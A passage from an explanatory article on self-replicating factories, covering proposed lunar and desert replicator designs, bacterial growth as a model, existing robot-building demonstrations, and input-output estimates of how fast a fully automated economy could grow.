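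Shrinking the shops affects imported electronics most. If each shop needs the same set of processors, cameras and motor controllers whatever its size, a ton of small shops needs 125 times as many sets as a ton of full-size ones. Feynman estimates that steel makes up 92% of the inputs by weight, lubricant and cutting fluid 6%, and everything else 2%, or about a kilogram per shop. He scaled down the whole US economy to get these shares, which is a weak basis for estimating the inputs to a machine full of sensors. Even at one kilogram per shop, production in the third year would require about a million tons of imported parts. One commenter objected that most of the effort goes into these parts and relatively little into the steel, and Feynman agreed that they are far more valuable per kilogram.

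Each shop draws 3 kilowatts, which over five weeks comes to about 190 megajoules per kilogram of new shop. That is a third of the figure for the lunar factory, though the lunar factory starts from soil rather than steel. A billion shops would draw 3 terawatts, roughly the world's average electricity generation. The five-week figure is a calculation for a shop with outside supplies of steel, power and electronics, and nobody has tested it in hardware.

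### Bacteria as measured factories

Bacteria copy themselves from simple materials, and biologists have measured how they divide their resources as they grow. *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* (Jun, Si and colleagues, 2017) explains the basic method. Researchers keep diluting a culture so that food never runs short, and after several generations the cells reach steady growth, with protein and cell numbers increasing at the same rate. Changing the food changes that rate. *E. coli* grows faster on glucose than on succinate because it needs fewer enzymes to use glucose, and it grows faster still when given ready-made amino acids, the building blocks of protein.

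Ribosomes make all of a cell's protein, including their own. If they produce k times their own protein mass per hour and make up a share φ of the cell's protein, total protein grows at a rate of kφ. This has the same form as the factory's growth rate without wear, fq. Freitas and Merkle use an assembly speed of about 15 to 40 amino acids a second. At that speed, a ribosome could assemble as many amino acids as its own proteins contain, roughly 7,500, in three to eight minutes.

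Matthew Scott, a co-author of the review by Jun and colleagues, measured the relation in *E. coli* with other researchers in 2010. The share of protein in ribosomes and their helper proteins rises in a straight line with the growth rate g, per hour:

φ = 0.066 + g/5.9

| Doubling time | Growth rate, per hour | Share of protein in ribosomes and helpers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.35 | 12% |
| 1 hour | 0.69 | 18% |
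| 30 minutes | 1.39 | 30% |

The slope means this machinery makes its own mass of protein about every ten minutes. If it made only more of itself, it could double in about seven minutes. Cells can't grow that fast because ribosomes need amino acids and energy, which other proteins must supply. Richer food reduces the need for those other proteins and leaves room for more ribosomes. Similarly, a factory can copy itself faster if it buys refined metal instead of digging ore.

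A growing bacterium turns nearly all of its output into more bacterium, so its replication fraction f is close to 1 at every growth rate in the table. The ribosome share measures something else, the division of labour inside the copy between machines that make machines and those that supply them, and this does change with growth rate. The 6.6% share at zero growth mainly reflects ribosomes that are present without adding to growth, rather than the replacement of worn parts, so it should not be read as a break-even fraction. To double faster, a factory needs a different mix of equipment as well as a larger f.

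Replication time also depends on whether production steps run in sequence or in parallel. *Catalytic Buffering for Optimal Scheduling of Self-Replication* (Pugatch, 2014) treats the cell as a factory with three production lines, which make small molecules, the protein-making and other machinery, and a copy of the DNA. If each line had to wait for the one before, their times would add up. With enough intermediate materials in stock from the previous round, all three can start at once, and the slowest sets the doubling time. For example, lines that take 20, 25 and 30 minutes would need 75 minutes in sequence but only 30 in parallel, and speeding up the 20-minute line would not shorten the parallel time.

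With a full set of stocks, the cell doesn't need a central plan. Any free machine can take any task that is ready, and the job still finishes in the shortest possible time. If stocks fall below one full set, some delay is unavoidable. Pugatch compared the theory with two sets of measurements of fast-growing *E. coli*. After rescaling, the variation in replication times fell on the single curve the theory predicts for well-balanced parallel lines. This evidence is indirect because the measurements covered replication times, not how the cells scheduled the work.

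A growing factory must double its stocks of parts along with everything else. If stored parts weigh a fifth as much as the working machinery, the factory has to make 20% more for each doubling. Keeping stocks is worthwhile only if it prevents enough idle time to raise output by more than a fifth.

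## Later designs and machines that have been built

No factory has come close to making all of its own parts, as a bacterium does. Since 1982 engineers have proposed two kinds of design to address this. Some simplify the factory until it might make every part itself. Others let it import the difficult parts, either permanently or until it can make them.

### Simple enough to copy

The physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt wanted to turn carbon dioxide into rock on a scale that would need more machinery than anyone could afford. According to Bass's 1995 magazine article *Robot, Build Thyself*, they began with back-of-the-envelope calculations and aimed only to show that their colony of desert robots, called auxons, was not impossible. The colony would start at the size of a football field. Freitas and Merkle assume one robot per 10 square metres, so at 20 kilograms each, the first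 robots would weigh about 10 tons in total, not counting the panels, tracks and ovens.

The design avoids scarce elements. Its ovens separate the ten most common elements in desert soil at up to 2,300°C, using process chemicals made from those same ten. The colony would therefore dig up little more soil than it turned into machinery, whereas the NASA factory needed about 40 times its own mass in soil. But Lackner and Wendt did not specify what the robots, ovens and chip plant would be made of, so they did not demonstrate closure.

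Bass gives a doubling time of six months and adds that the colony could cover the continent in ten years, but these figures are inconsistent. Ten years allows 20 doublings, which would expand a colony the size of a football field to about 5,600 square kilometres. North America has an area of about 25 million square kilometres, so covering it in ten years would take 32 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. That is still within the range of three to six months that Freitas and Merkle report.

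The expected energy output gives a rough limit on how fast the colony can double. Lackner and Wendt thought a million square kilometres of auxons could produce 25 times the world's electricity, or about 38 watts per square metre at mid-1990s levels. To double every six months, the colony can then use at most about 860 megajoules to build each new square metre, including its share of ovens, tracks and robots. At the NASA factory's 540 megajoules per kilogram, that is enough to make 1.6 kilograms of equipment, less than the robots alone weigh. At the 76 megajoules per kilogram that aluminium takes on Earth, it is enough to make 11 kilograms. A six-month doubling time therefore requires far more efficient chemistry than NASA's, or very light equipment.

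Suthakorn, Chirikjian and Zhou (2002) also aimed for simplicity in their proposed lunar factory. The NASA design used lasers to finish precision parts, so its factory would have had to make lasers. In the newer design, as Freitas and Merkle describe it, the factory casts its parts in moulds and can use the castings to make new moulds. Rail guns would shoot finished copies, packed in iron casings, to distant parts of the Moon to relieve crowding.

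NASA funded Gregory Chirikjian to develop the idea in 2003 and 2004. Relays and vacuum tubes would control the robots, because a lunar factory could make them more easily than chips. A rocket would carry only 5 to 10 tons of equipment, consisting of two robots, a small furnace, moulds, mirrors and solar panels. Operators on Earth would use it to build the full factory, which would cover about a square kilometre, nearly 90 times the area of the NASA seed's platform. Only the full factory could copy itself, so the first doubling could not start until it was built. Chirikjian's conclusions, which Freitas and Merkle quote at length, give no replication time. He judged the factory feasible if engineers could combine existing technologies in new ways over the next 10 to 40 years.

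Ellery's 2016 paper *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* goes further in giving up modern electronics. A chip plant costs about $10 billion and uses around 30 processes, so the design has no transistors or high-efficiency solar cells. The essential part is the electric motor, because lathes, pumps, excavators and 3D printers are all largely arrangements of motors. Ellery's laboratory built several prototype motors. The first, with printed plastic parts, had too much friction. A metal version worked but turned only about once a second. A more conventional motor with a layered core ran much faster, though nobody had yet printed a complete one.

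In Ellery's illustration, a 1-ton seed factory would cost $2 billion to land. If each unit makes two copies per generation, the population passes 1,000 in under seven generations and a million in under 13, and the launch cost per kilogram of factory falls from $2 million to $2,000 and then to $2. Ellery doesn't give the length of a generation, so the doubling time can't be calculated. In a later paper, *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value*, Ellery argues that this growth can outweigh discounting. Whether it does depends on how long a generation takes.

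*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) adds asteroid material to the lunar supplies to reach full physical closure. It also proposes nuclear fission, using lunar resources, to power the factory through the two-week night. The fuel would be hard to obtain. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) cites an average of 2 parts per million of uranium in lunar material. At that concentration, the 4,000 tons of soil needed for one NASA factory contain 8 kilograms of uranium, of which less than 60 grams is the readily fissile isotope.

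### Bringing the difficult parts along

Borgue and Hein accept partial closure. Their probe weighs 70 kilograms, not counting spare parts, and collects material from asteroids. It prints parts from "metal clay", a mixture of metal powder and binder, and assembles them with the same arm it uses to dig. For each copy, it makes 47 kilograms of parts and uses 23 kilograms of electronics, solar cells and other parts brought from Earth. That is 67% closure by mass, which they round to 70%.

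The rounding affects whether the probe is worth launching. A conventional probe without mining and printing equipment would weigh 25 kilograms. The first self-copying probe adds 45 kilograms to the launch and each copy saves only 2 kilograms, so breaking even takes 24 probes. With exactly 70% closure, each copy would need 21 kilograms of imports, and breaking even would take 13 probes. Borgue and Hein's own estimate is about 17 replications, falling to four at 90% closure. They count only launch costs. To make 17 copies, the probe would have to carry about 390 kilograms of stored parts.

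The probe design includes no replication time. Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, lists a commercial metal printer that makes 16 cubic centimetres an hour. At that speed, printing 47 kilograms of steel would take a little over two weeks, but the commercial printer weighs 97 kilograms and the probe's printer weighs 5. Mining, sintering and assembly would add time.

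Shubov's own design is a far larger factory that makes almost all of its parts and imports the most complicated ones. Astronauts would run it on Mercury, Mars or an asteroid, and operators on Earth would run a lunar version remotely. Shubov does not calculate a seed mass or a doubling time, but suggests that a factory doubling in under a year could become a large colony within two decades. The colony would reach several million tons after 10 to 12 doublings, which implies a mass of roughly one to several thousand tons when steady growth begins.

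Shubov estimates how quickly metalworking machines produce their own weight. A plate-rolling machine takes two days and a nut-making machine takes 10 to 26 days. Because a typical part passes through about five machines, the estimate for the whole process is 12 to 20 days. In a factory that doubles every year, such machines would make up only 2–4% of the total mass, so they would hardly limit growth. Mining, smelting, power or labour is more likely to limit it. Shubov expects the number of astronauts to slightly less than double each time the factory doubles, so the factory's growth depends on the supply of people.

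### A lunar industry that starts crude

Imports can also be temporary. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016; first published in 2013) models a lunar industry that becomes self-sufficient over several generations of machines. The first generation weighs 7.7 tons and contains five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine for making solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and a power station.

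This set cannot copy itself, because it makes no electronics and only poor alloys. Instead, it builds a cruder second generation of machines, which must be 2.5 times as heavy to do the same work. Those machines produce a wider range of materials, and the next generation is lighter and contains more electronics made on the Moon. The import figures in the table are calculated from the first set's parts list, excluding the power station.

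| Generation | Weight compared with first set | Electronics made on the Moon | Imports per set | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | none | everything | from Earth |
| 2.0 and 2.5 | 2.5 | none, then a few crude components | 800 kg (6%) | from Earth |
| 3.0 | 1.5 | 90% | 40 kg (0.5%) | from Earth, with trials of autonomy |
| 4.0 | 1 | 95% | 20 kg (0.3%) | closely supervised autonomy |
| 5.0 | 1 | 99% | 4 kg (0.07%) | loosely supervised autonomy |
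| 6.0 | 1 | 100% | none | nearly full autonomy |

Importing 6% is practical while the industry consists of a few sets. An industry of 40,000 tons would have to import about 2,700 tons of electronics if it made none itself, but less than 30 tons if it made 99% of them.

The eight printers together make 4 kilograms of parts an hour and run 70% of the time, so the first set makes about 24 tons a year, or three times its own weight. A crude set needs about 12 tons of lunar-made parts and takes six months to build. It would take two and a half months if it weighed the same as the first set. Starting with crude equipment therefore lowers the launch mass but slows the first round of copying.

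Metzger and colleagues assumed that each generation lasts two years and ran the model at two speeds. At full speed, the industry grows to 40,000 tons and 100,000 robots after landing 41 tons from Earth. At half speed, it grows to 156 tons and 60 robots but needs only 12 tons from Earth. If the six steps between the first and last generations take two years each, the fast industry doubles about once a year on average and the slow one about every three years. They assume that energy use triples every year after closure, which is a doubling time of under eight months.

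Running at half speed affects growth like a replication fraction of 0.5, since the idle half of the capacity can go to experiments, improvements or products. Halving the output of six generations in a row would make the final industry 64 times smaller. In the model it is 256 times smaller, probably because some of the output is set aside in fixed amounts. Generation 3.0 makes 80 tons of construction equipment, and 4.0 uses 10 tons of metal in clean buildings for making electronics. Generation 5.0 supplies 120 tons of spacecraft to carry 72 tons of equipment and robots to the asteroid belt. These amounts total less than 1% of the full-speed industry's final mass but more than the entire mass of the half-speed industry.

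The fast industry's replication fraction also depends on whether fluids count as output. About 99% of the solid parts go into more industry, but only around half of all output by mass does. The spacecraft need about 1,400 tons of propellant, which is 2.8% of the fluids that all the generations produce, so total fluid output is about 50,000 tons. That is more than the final mass of machinery, and much of it could serve as propellant or supplies for people.

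The model is a spreadsheet, and some of its inputs are better supported than others. The excavator masses are based on machines that engineers had tested in the field, and NASA and its partners had tested oxygen plants on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Kea. The assumed printing speed of 0.5 kilograms an hour per printer has weaker support, because commercial machines at the time printed only 0.10 to 0.15. At those speeds, a generation might have to last ten years.

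Adding printers helps only up to a point, because the industry has to copy the printers too. Metzger and colleagues calculate that a 300-kilogram printer working 70% of the time at 0.1 kilograms an hour makes its own weight in about three months, but the correct figure is nearly six months, or 15 months if the copy is 2.5 times as heavy as the printer. They suggest printing moulds and casting most parts, as in Chirikjian's factory, and expect this method to reach 1 kilogram an hour.

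If sunlight is available for power 40% of the time instead of 70%, the industry ends up less than a tenth of the size. If the robots take three times as long to assemble each machine, the mass launched in the fast case doubles to 83 tons, because the early generations need more robots from Earth.

Operators on Earth control the first robots, although a signal takes about 2.5 seconds to go to the Moon and back. Each operator works in a virtual copy of the site, and the robot repeats the movements. This is practical for a few dozen robots. Running 100,000 of them 70% of the time would take about 300,000 operators working 40 hours a week, so the fast case depends on robots becoming nearly autonomous. In *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), Metzger expected the industry to take several decades to establish.

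### The designs compared

The doubling times in this table are estimates or model results, and no one has measured any of them on a working factory.

| Design | Seed | Closure | Replication or doubling time | Output left for products | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxons (1995) | about 10 tons of robots, plus panels, tracks and ovens | full closure intended, not shown | 3–6 months | none until the target size, then all | rough estimate |
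| Chirikjian's lunar factory (2002–2004) | 5–10 tons to build the first factory | full or nearly full closure intended | not given | surplus energy, amount not given | seed mass estimated |
| Metzger and colleagues, full speed (2013) | 7.7 tons, 41 tons landed in total | about 94% at first, then 100% | about 1 year on average | under 1% of solid parts, much of the fluids | simulated from assumed inputs |
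| Metzger and colleagues, half speed (2013) | 7.7 tons, 12 tons landed in total | about 94% at first, then 100% | about 3 years on average | up to half of capacity | simulated from assumed inputs |
| Ellery (2016) | 1 ton | near 100% required | not given | none until there are enough copies, then all | seed mass assumed to illustrate cost |
| Borgue and Hein (2020) | 70 kg, plus 23 kg of parts per copy | 67–70% | not given | the probes are the product | closure derived from a mass estimate |
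| Shubov (2021) | not given, thousands of tons implied | "almost all" parts | under 1 year desired | metals and propellant, amount not given | assumed |

### What machines have copied so far

The machines built so far carry out much less of the replication process than the designs call for. A NASA-funded team quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Study finds self-replicating nanomachines feasible* counted only two small projects with any non-trivial physical success before 2003. Most demonstrations since then have also started from finished modules.

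A LEGO robot from Chirikjian's group copied itself in 135 seconds. In 2005 Victor Zykov and colleagues at Cornell University demonstrated a stack of four motorised cubes that built a second stack in about two and a half minutes. People placed the new cubes at fixed feeding points.

Chirikjian's group also worked on the control system. According to Freitas and Merkle, the group built a circuit from transistors mounted in LEGO blocks. A conveyor belt fed it instructions line by line, and it directed a robot arm to pick up parts for a new circuit and a new set of instructions. The group also showed that it could assemble an actuator from cast shapes and molten metal, using stand-ins for lunar materials. It partly demonstrated a way to sort lunar soil, but did not connect these steps into a process from soil to finished robot.

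RepRap, an open-source 3D printer, comes closer to making its own parts. It prints its plastic components, but Ellery lists threaded metal rods, motors, electronics and sensors among the parts it cannot make. It also cannot assemble itself, gather raw material or generate power.

| Machine | What it made or assembled | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| LEGO robot | joined modules into a second robot | finished modules, placed at known spots |
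| Cornell cubes | stacked cubes into a second robot | finished cubes, power and feeding points |
| LEGO circuit | directed the assembly of a second circuit and its instructions | transistor blocks, robot arm and conveyor belt |
| RepRap printer | its own plastic parts | plastic, metal rods, motors, electronics, power and assembly |

None of these machines made its motors and electronics as well as its structure. In *Robotic Self-Replication*, Moses and Chirikjian (2019) still treated robots that replicate themselves from raw materials as a goal for engineers.

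### Robots that help build robots

Commercial robot factories work at a much larger scale but with more outside help. The Japanese manufacturer Fanuc has used its own robots to make robots since the early 2000s, in plants that can run for long periods with few people present. The robots move, machine and assemble parts. Fanuc still buys steel and microchips, and people design and maintain the production lines.

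In March 2025, Figure, an American company that makes humanoid robots, announced a plant with a target initial capacity of up to 12,000 robots a year and said that its own humanoids would help build them. The humanoids would replace some human labour, but they would not supply the factory's chips, metals or machine tools. The replication fraction would also be low, since most of the robots are for customers. If the plant kept 240 of 12,000 robots for its own use, the fraction would be 2% by number.

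Automated factories also depend on people for small jobs. A commenter on *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* mentions changing the inserts in cutting tools and pulling out tangles of metal shavings. If a machine shop has to stop until someone clears a tangle, its specific output depends on that person's schedule as well as the speed of the machines.

Companies and space agencies have tested individual steps of lunar manufacturing. In 2023 the rocket company Blue Origin reported making solar cells and electrical wire from simulated lunar soil. The laboratory work showed that soil can supply important parts of a power system, but production on the Moon was still a plan, and the work did not show that the equipment could copy itself. NASA's Resource Prospector mission, which Ellery took as a starting point for a self-replicating machine, would have extracted water and oxygen on the Moon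 in 2020, but NASA cancelled it in 2018.

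## The fastest growth that input-output tables allow

Figure's robot plant buys its chips, metals and machine tools from other companies, which buy their own equipment from still others. Taken together, the industries of a large country have nearly complete closure, except for some imports and the workers. If machines also did the workers' jobs, the economy would be a single self-replicating factory, and its growth would depend on how much equipment it takes to make more equipment.

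### Two industries that supply each other

Suppose an economy has only steelworks and machine builders. A steelworks needs half a ton of machinery to make a ton of steel a year. A machine builder needs one ton of machinery to make a ton of machinery a year, and uses up one ton of steel in the process. All machinery wears out at 10% a year, and nobody consumes anything.

With 500 tons of machinery in the steelworks and 1,000 tons at the machine builders, the economy makes 1,000 tons of steel a year and turns all of it into machinery. After replacing 150 tons of worn machinery, it adds 850 tons to a stock of 1,500 tons, so it grows at 0.57 per year. The growth equation for a single factory gives the same result, with q = 1,000/1,500, f = 1 and d = 0.1. This q counts only machinery as output because the economy uses up all the steel it makes.

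The same 1,500 tons of machinery grow more slowly in any other mix:

| Machinery in steelworks | Machinery at machine builders | New machinery a year | Growth rate, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 tons | 1,250 tons | 500 tons | 0.23 |
| 500 tons | 1,000 tons | 1,000 tons | 0.57 |
| 750 tons | 750 tons | 750 tons | 0.40 |

The machine builders run short of steel if the steelworks have too little machinery, and unused steel piles up if the steelworks have too much. A supplier that needs a lot of capital also slows the whole economy. If steelworks needed a full ton of machinery for each ton of steel they made per year, the highest possible growth rate would be 0.40, even if the machine builders worked as before.

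Calculating from prices gives the same rate. If a ton of steel costs a third as much as a ton of machinery, both industries earn 57% a year on their machinery after wear. At any other price ratio, one industry earns more than the other and attracts investment.

John von Neumann proved a general version of this result in 1937, a decade before his work on self-copying machines. In his paper, translated as *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, industries can use one another's products as inputs. There can also be more production methods than goods, so the solution also determines which methods are worth using. According to QuantEcon's lecture notes, *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)*, the fastest growth rate equals the interest rate if no group of industries can supply itself without the others. Goods in surplus have a price of zero, and methods that would lose money are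 not used.

For an economy with many industries, the balance for each product is:

output = inputs used up + replacement of worn capital + new capital

In symbols, this is x = Ax + Dx + gBx, where x lists the yearly output of every industry. For each unit of yearly output, table A gives the products an industry uses up, D gives the worn capital it must replace each year, and B gives the capital it must own. An economy growing at rate g must add a fraction g to that capital every year, which is the term gBx. In the example, A contains the ton of steel in each ton of machinery, and B contains the half ton and one ton of machinery that the two industries need.

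The largest g that satisfies the balance is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests everything beyond replacement. A theorem about tables of non-negative numbers guarantees that a particular mix of industries achieves this rate. An economy that starts with a different mix should move towards this one if it will be growing for a long time, whatever it will produce in the end. The second part of Damon Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* calls this the turnpike theorem, because the fastest way to make a long journey is usually to take the motorway, even if reaching it requires a detour.

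### The American economy as one factory

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) recounts that Leontief used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. The Census Bureau surveys businesses for the American tables every five years, and the tables take years to compile, so the latest detailed set is for 2017.

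Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, used these tables in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* to calculate the von Neumann growth rate of the United States. A revision in May 2026 made the assumptions about robots and computing more realistic and lowered the growth rates somewhat.

The calculation starts with the materials and services that each of 398 industries buys from the others. Government records show how much capital industries own in about 60 categories of equipment and structures, from trucks to warehouses. These records cover only about 70 broad industries, so each of the 398 is assigned the same capital per dollar of output as its broad industry. Binder adds roads, water systems and public power companies, which raises total capital from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. The rate of wear depends on the type of asset. Utilities own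 mostly long-lived structures and lose around 3% of their capital a year, while electronics manufacturers lose more than 15% a year on most of theirs.

Most factories could produce more with the equipment they have. In a Census survey, manufacturers estimate how much they could make at full capacity on their existing shifts, and how much in a national emergency, with staff working around the clock and normal stops for maintenance. Binder adds a theoretical maximum in which every plant runs 168 hours a week without stopping. Longer hours reduce the machinery needed per unit of output but not the materials. In the model, wear depends only on the equipment's age. If wear rose in proportion to output, growth rates would be lower by about 0.025 per year for emergency running and 0.09 per year for running 168 hours a week.

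### What it costs to replace the workers

Binder first treats labour as free, then adds one industry that makes robot bodies and another that runs data centres. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and works nearly all the time, doing the work of about four people. At $30 an hour, that work is worth $260,000 a year, so the robot pays for itself in six weeks. Humanoid robots currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but manufacturers build them in small numbers. Binder bases the $30,000 price on the cost of making cars, which contain similar parts.

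The software that controls the robots and does the office work runs in data centres. Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations a second are probably enough to match a human brain, with a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. At that figure, a server with eight AI chips replaces about 130 workers, because it runs nonstop while each person works only about 2,000 hours a year. The server costs $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply. Binder gives a payback time of about a week, but at the model's $70,000 a year per worker, it would be about two and a half weeks.

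Replacing one manual worker takes about $7,500 worth of robots and $3,300 worth of data centres. The United States already has more than $200,000 of other capital for each of its roughly 150 million workers, so having to build robots and data centres slows growth only slightly. In the fastest-growing mix of output, robot manufacturing makes up 1.4% and data centres 0.5%.

If robot bodies and computing needs are both ten times as expensive, the growth rate with emergency running falls from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, and the doubling time rises from 0.88 to 1.5 years. Binder's later article says that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly. That understates the effect, since the doubling time lengthens by 70%, though the economy would still grow far faster than any today.

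### The results

If labour is free and plants run as they do now, the growth rate is 0.61 per year, a doubling time of 1.1 years. Paying for robots and computing lowers it to 0.56. Running plants at emergency levels raises it to 0.79, and construction lags and costlier mining then lower it to 0.59, a doubling time of 1.2 years. If plants never stop, the rate with the same adjustments is 0.95, a doubling time of about nine months. Binder expects the growth rate of an automated economy to fall between 0.59 and 0.95.

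| Costs included, step by step | Plants run as now | Full capacity on existing shifts | Emergency running | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing added | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and fuel added | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction lags added | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

The growth rates for a 168-hour week are probably too high. The Census survey covers only manufacturing, so for mining and construction Binder uses average working weeks of 46 and 40 hours. But those averages measure how long each worker works, and many mines and oil wells already run day and night in shifts, so they have much less idle time than a 46-hour week suggests.

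The lags in the last row are one month for equipment and six months for structures. An average wait of six months corresponds to a year of construction. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Binder thinks robot crews could finish in three to six months, which would make the lag for structures shorter than the one in the table.

Construction makes up about half of new capital, which puts the average lag at 0.29 years. With this average, the one-factory lag equation also lowers the growth rate from 0.70 to 0.59. Even with a lag of two years for structures and 0.1 years for equipment, the growth rate for emergency running, before mining costs, falls only from 0.79 to 0.48.

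The economy that grows this fast looks very different from today's:

| Industry | Share of output now | Share in the fastest-growing mix |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |

Machinery's share rises about 16-fold. The shares use today's prices, which would change as the economy shifted towards heavy industry.

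### The same calculation for other rich countries

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 countries with coarser data from the OECD. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54. Ireland is left out because multinational companies book profits there on goods made elsewhere, which makes the country seem to produce a lot with little capital. The United Kingdom is left out because its capital data have a quality problem. The American rate is 0.54 in this dataset, compared with 0.61 in the more detailed one.

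German and French factories use much the same kinds of machines, so part of the gap between the two countries' rates probably comes from how statisticians value capital. The size of Germany's machinery industry doesn't explain its low rate, because the calculation uses the best mix of industries, whatever mix a country has now. Binder found no reliable data for China but expects a somewhat higher rate because production there uses more labour and less capital.

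### Ore, oil and electricity

A growing economy has to mine poorer deposits, which takes more equipment for each ton of metal or barrel of oil. Binder tested the effect of this by multiplying the capital that mining needs. Without any increase in that capital, the growth rate for emergency running is 0.79 per year.

| Capital needed per unit of mining output | Copper, nickel, lead and zinc only | Oil and gas only | All mining |
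|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 5 times | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 10 times | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 20 times | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Metals matter little because their mines hold a small part of the economy's capital. Among the bulk metals, copper production is the hardest to expand. The average grade of mined copper ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5%. Binder estimates that doubling the world's capital stock would lower the grade of the poorest ore in use to 0.37%, and a tenfold expansion would lower it to about 0.15%. At that grade, copper mines would need 3.3 times as much capital per ton.

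In rock with less than about 0.1% copper, the copper atoms sit inside ordinary silicate minerals, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring and motors before ores get that poor, though the parts would be somewhat bulkier. Binder estimates that poorer metal ores would reduce the growth rate by a total of about 0.02 per year over the first several doublings.

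Oil is a more serious limit. About 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Building a second capital stock the size of today's would use 700–1,000 billion barrels, and expanding to five times today's size would use 2,500–3,500 billion. Gas and coal would last longer, but burning them on this scale would do enormous damage to the climate. An economy that doubles every year would therefore have to replace oil within a few years, and electricity is the obvious substitute.

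Binder modelled full electrification by replacing the whole power grid with one source at a time and converting all other fossil fuel use to electricity. The rates below assume emergency running with robots and computing, but no lags.

| Power source | 2023 costs | Projected 2030 costs | Projected 2035 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar without storage | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
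| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

Solar or wind alone can't run factories through a calm night, and Binder agrees that even four hours of batteries are not enough for a solar-only grid. The lower rows are therefore more realistic, though a real grid would mix sources.

These results make the main estimate of 0.59 look optimistic for an economy without fossil fuels. That estimate allows for costlier mining and fuel by doubling mining capital, which lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.70. Switching to nuclear power, or to solar power with batteries, lowers the rate to between 0.45 and 0.50 at 2030 costs. With the average lag of 0.29 years, those rates fall to about 0.40 to 0.44, a doubling time of 1.6 to 1.7 years. Binder's later article likewise puts the doubling time of an electrified economy closer to two years than to one.

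### Methods better suited to robots

All these rates are for industries that keep their 2017 methods, which managers chose when labour was expensive and interest rates were low. In the third part of the series, Binder estimates that the economy could grow faster with other methods that exist or once existed, at 1 to 2 per year, which means doubling every four to eight months.

The simplest change, and the one in which Binder has the most confidence, is to leave out what only human workers need, such as office blocks, payroll departments and driver's cabs. This raises the growth rate for emergency running from 0.68 to 0.88. The 0.68 uses separate lags for each industry, shortened to the fastest times that builders have achieved, and leaves out costlier mining.

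Another is to build lighter equipment that wears out sooner. Suppose the machine builders in the two-industry economy can make machinery that weighs 20% less for the same output but wears out at 20% a year instead of 10%. When interest is 5%, interest and wear come to the equivalent of 15 tons a year on 100 tons of the old machinery and 20 tons on 80 tons of the lighter machinery, so firms buy the heavier kind. If capital earns 57% a year, the totals are 67 and 61 tons, and the lighter kind is better. Using it raises the economy's growth rate from 0.57 to 0.63.

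It is uncertain how far real equipment could go in this direction. Foundations must still carry their loads, and power lines their current, even if they only need to last a short time. Binder's limits for each type of equipment are estimates by the AI model Claude and are not based on measurements.

Binder also considers better management and using more labour. The best tenth of American plants produce at least 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant, and Binder assumes AI could close about a third of the spread between plants. Robots and computing would cost around 8% of a human wage, so industries could use more labour and less machinery. But economists have measured this kind of substitution only for small changes in wages, and Binder warns against taking the results too seriously.

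Older production methods also need less capital. The free-labour growth rate of the United States has more than halved since 1947, mainly because firms replaced workers with machinery. Binder imagines a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and a modern one with five. If robots are cheap, the old mill may be better because it needs less machinery per ton of steel.

To test this, Binder let a computer program choose the best method for each product from the tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. If the program chooses the 1972 method for smelting aluminium, it must accept everything that method used, including 1972 buildings. Only 97 of the 398 industries make products similar enough to compare across the years. Robots and computing always come from the 2017 table.

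| Methods | Growth rate, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Facilities for people removed | 0.88 | 9 months |
| Also better management, lighter capital and more labour | 1.28–1.41 | 6 to 6½ months |
| Facilities for people removed, older methods for goods compared by weight or energy | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Older methods for all 97 industries, better management and lighter capital | 1.69–1.84 | 4½ to 5 months |

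The rate of 1.12 is the best supported of those above 1, because a ton of aluminium in 1947 was much like a ton today. The highest rates also depend on price indexes that try to separate better quality from inflation. The capital data for 1947 use the mix of assets from 1963, and Binder applies 2017 factory hours to every year.

None of the rates above 1 allow for more expensive ore or the end of cheap oil. In the fourth part, replacing fossil fuels with today's solar panels cuts the growth rate from 1.15 to 0.48, with facilities for people removed and before accounting for lags. An economy without fossil fuels could therefore reach 1 to 2 per year only if it also had power plants that took much less time than today's to generate the energy used to build them.

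### Where the method could fail

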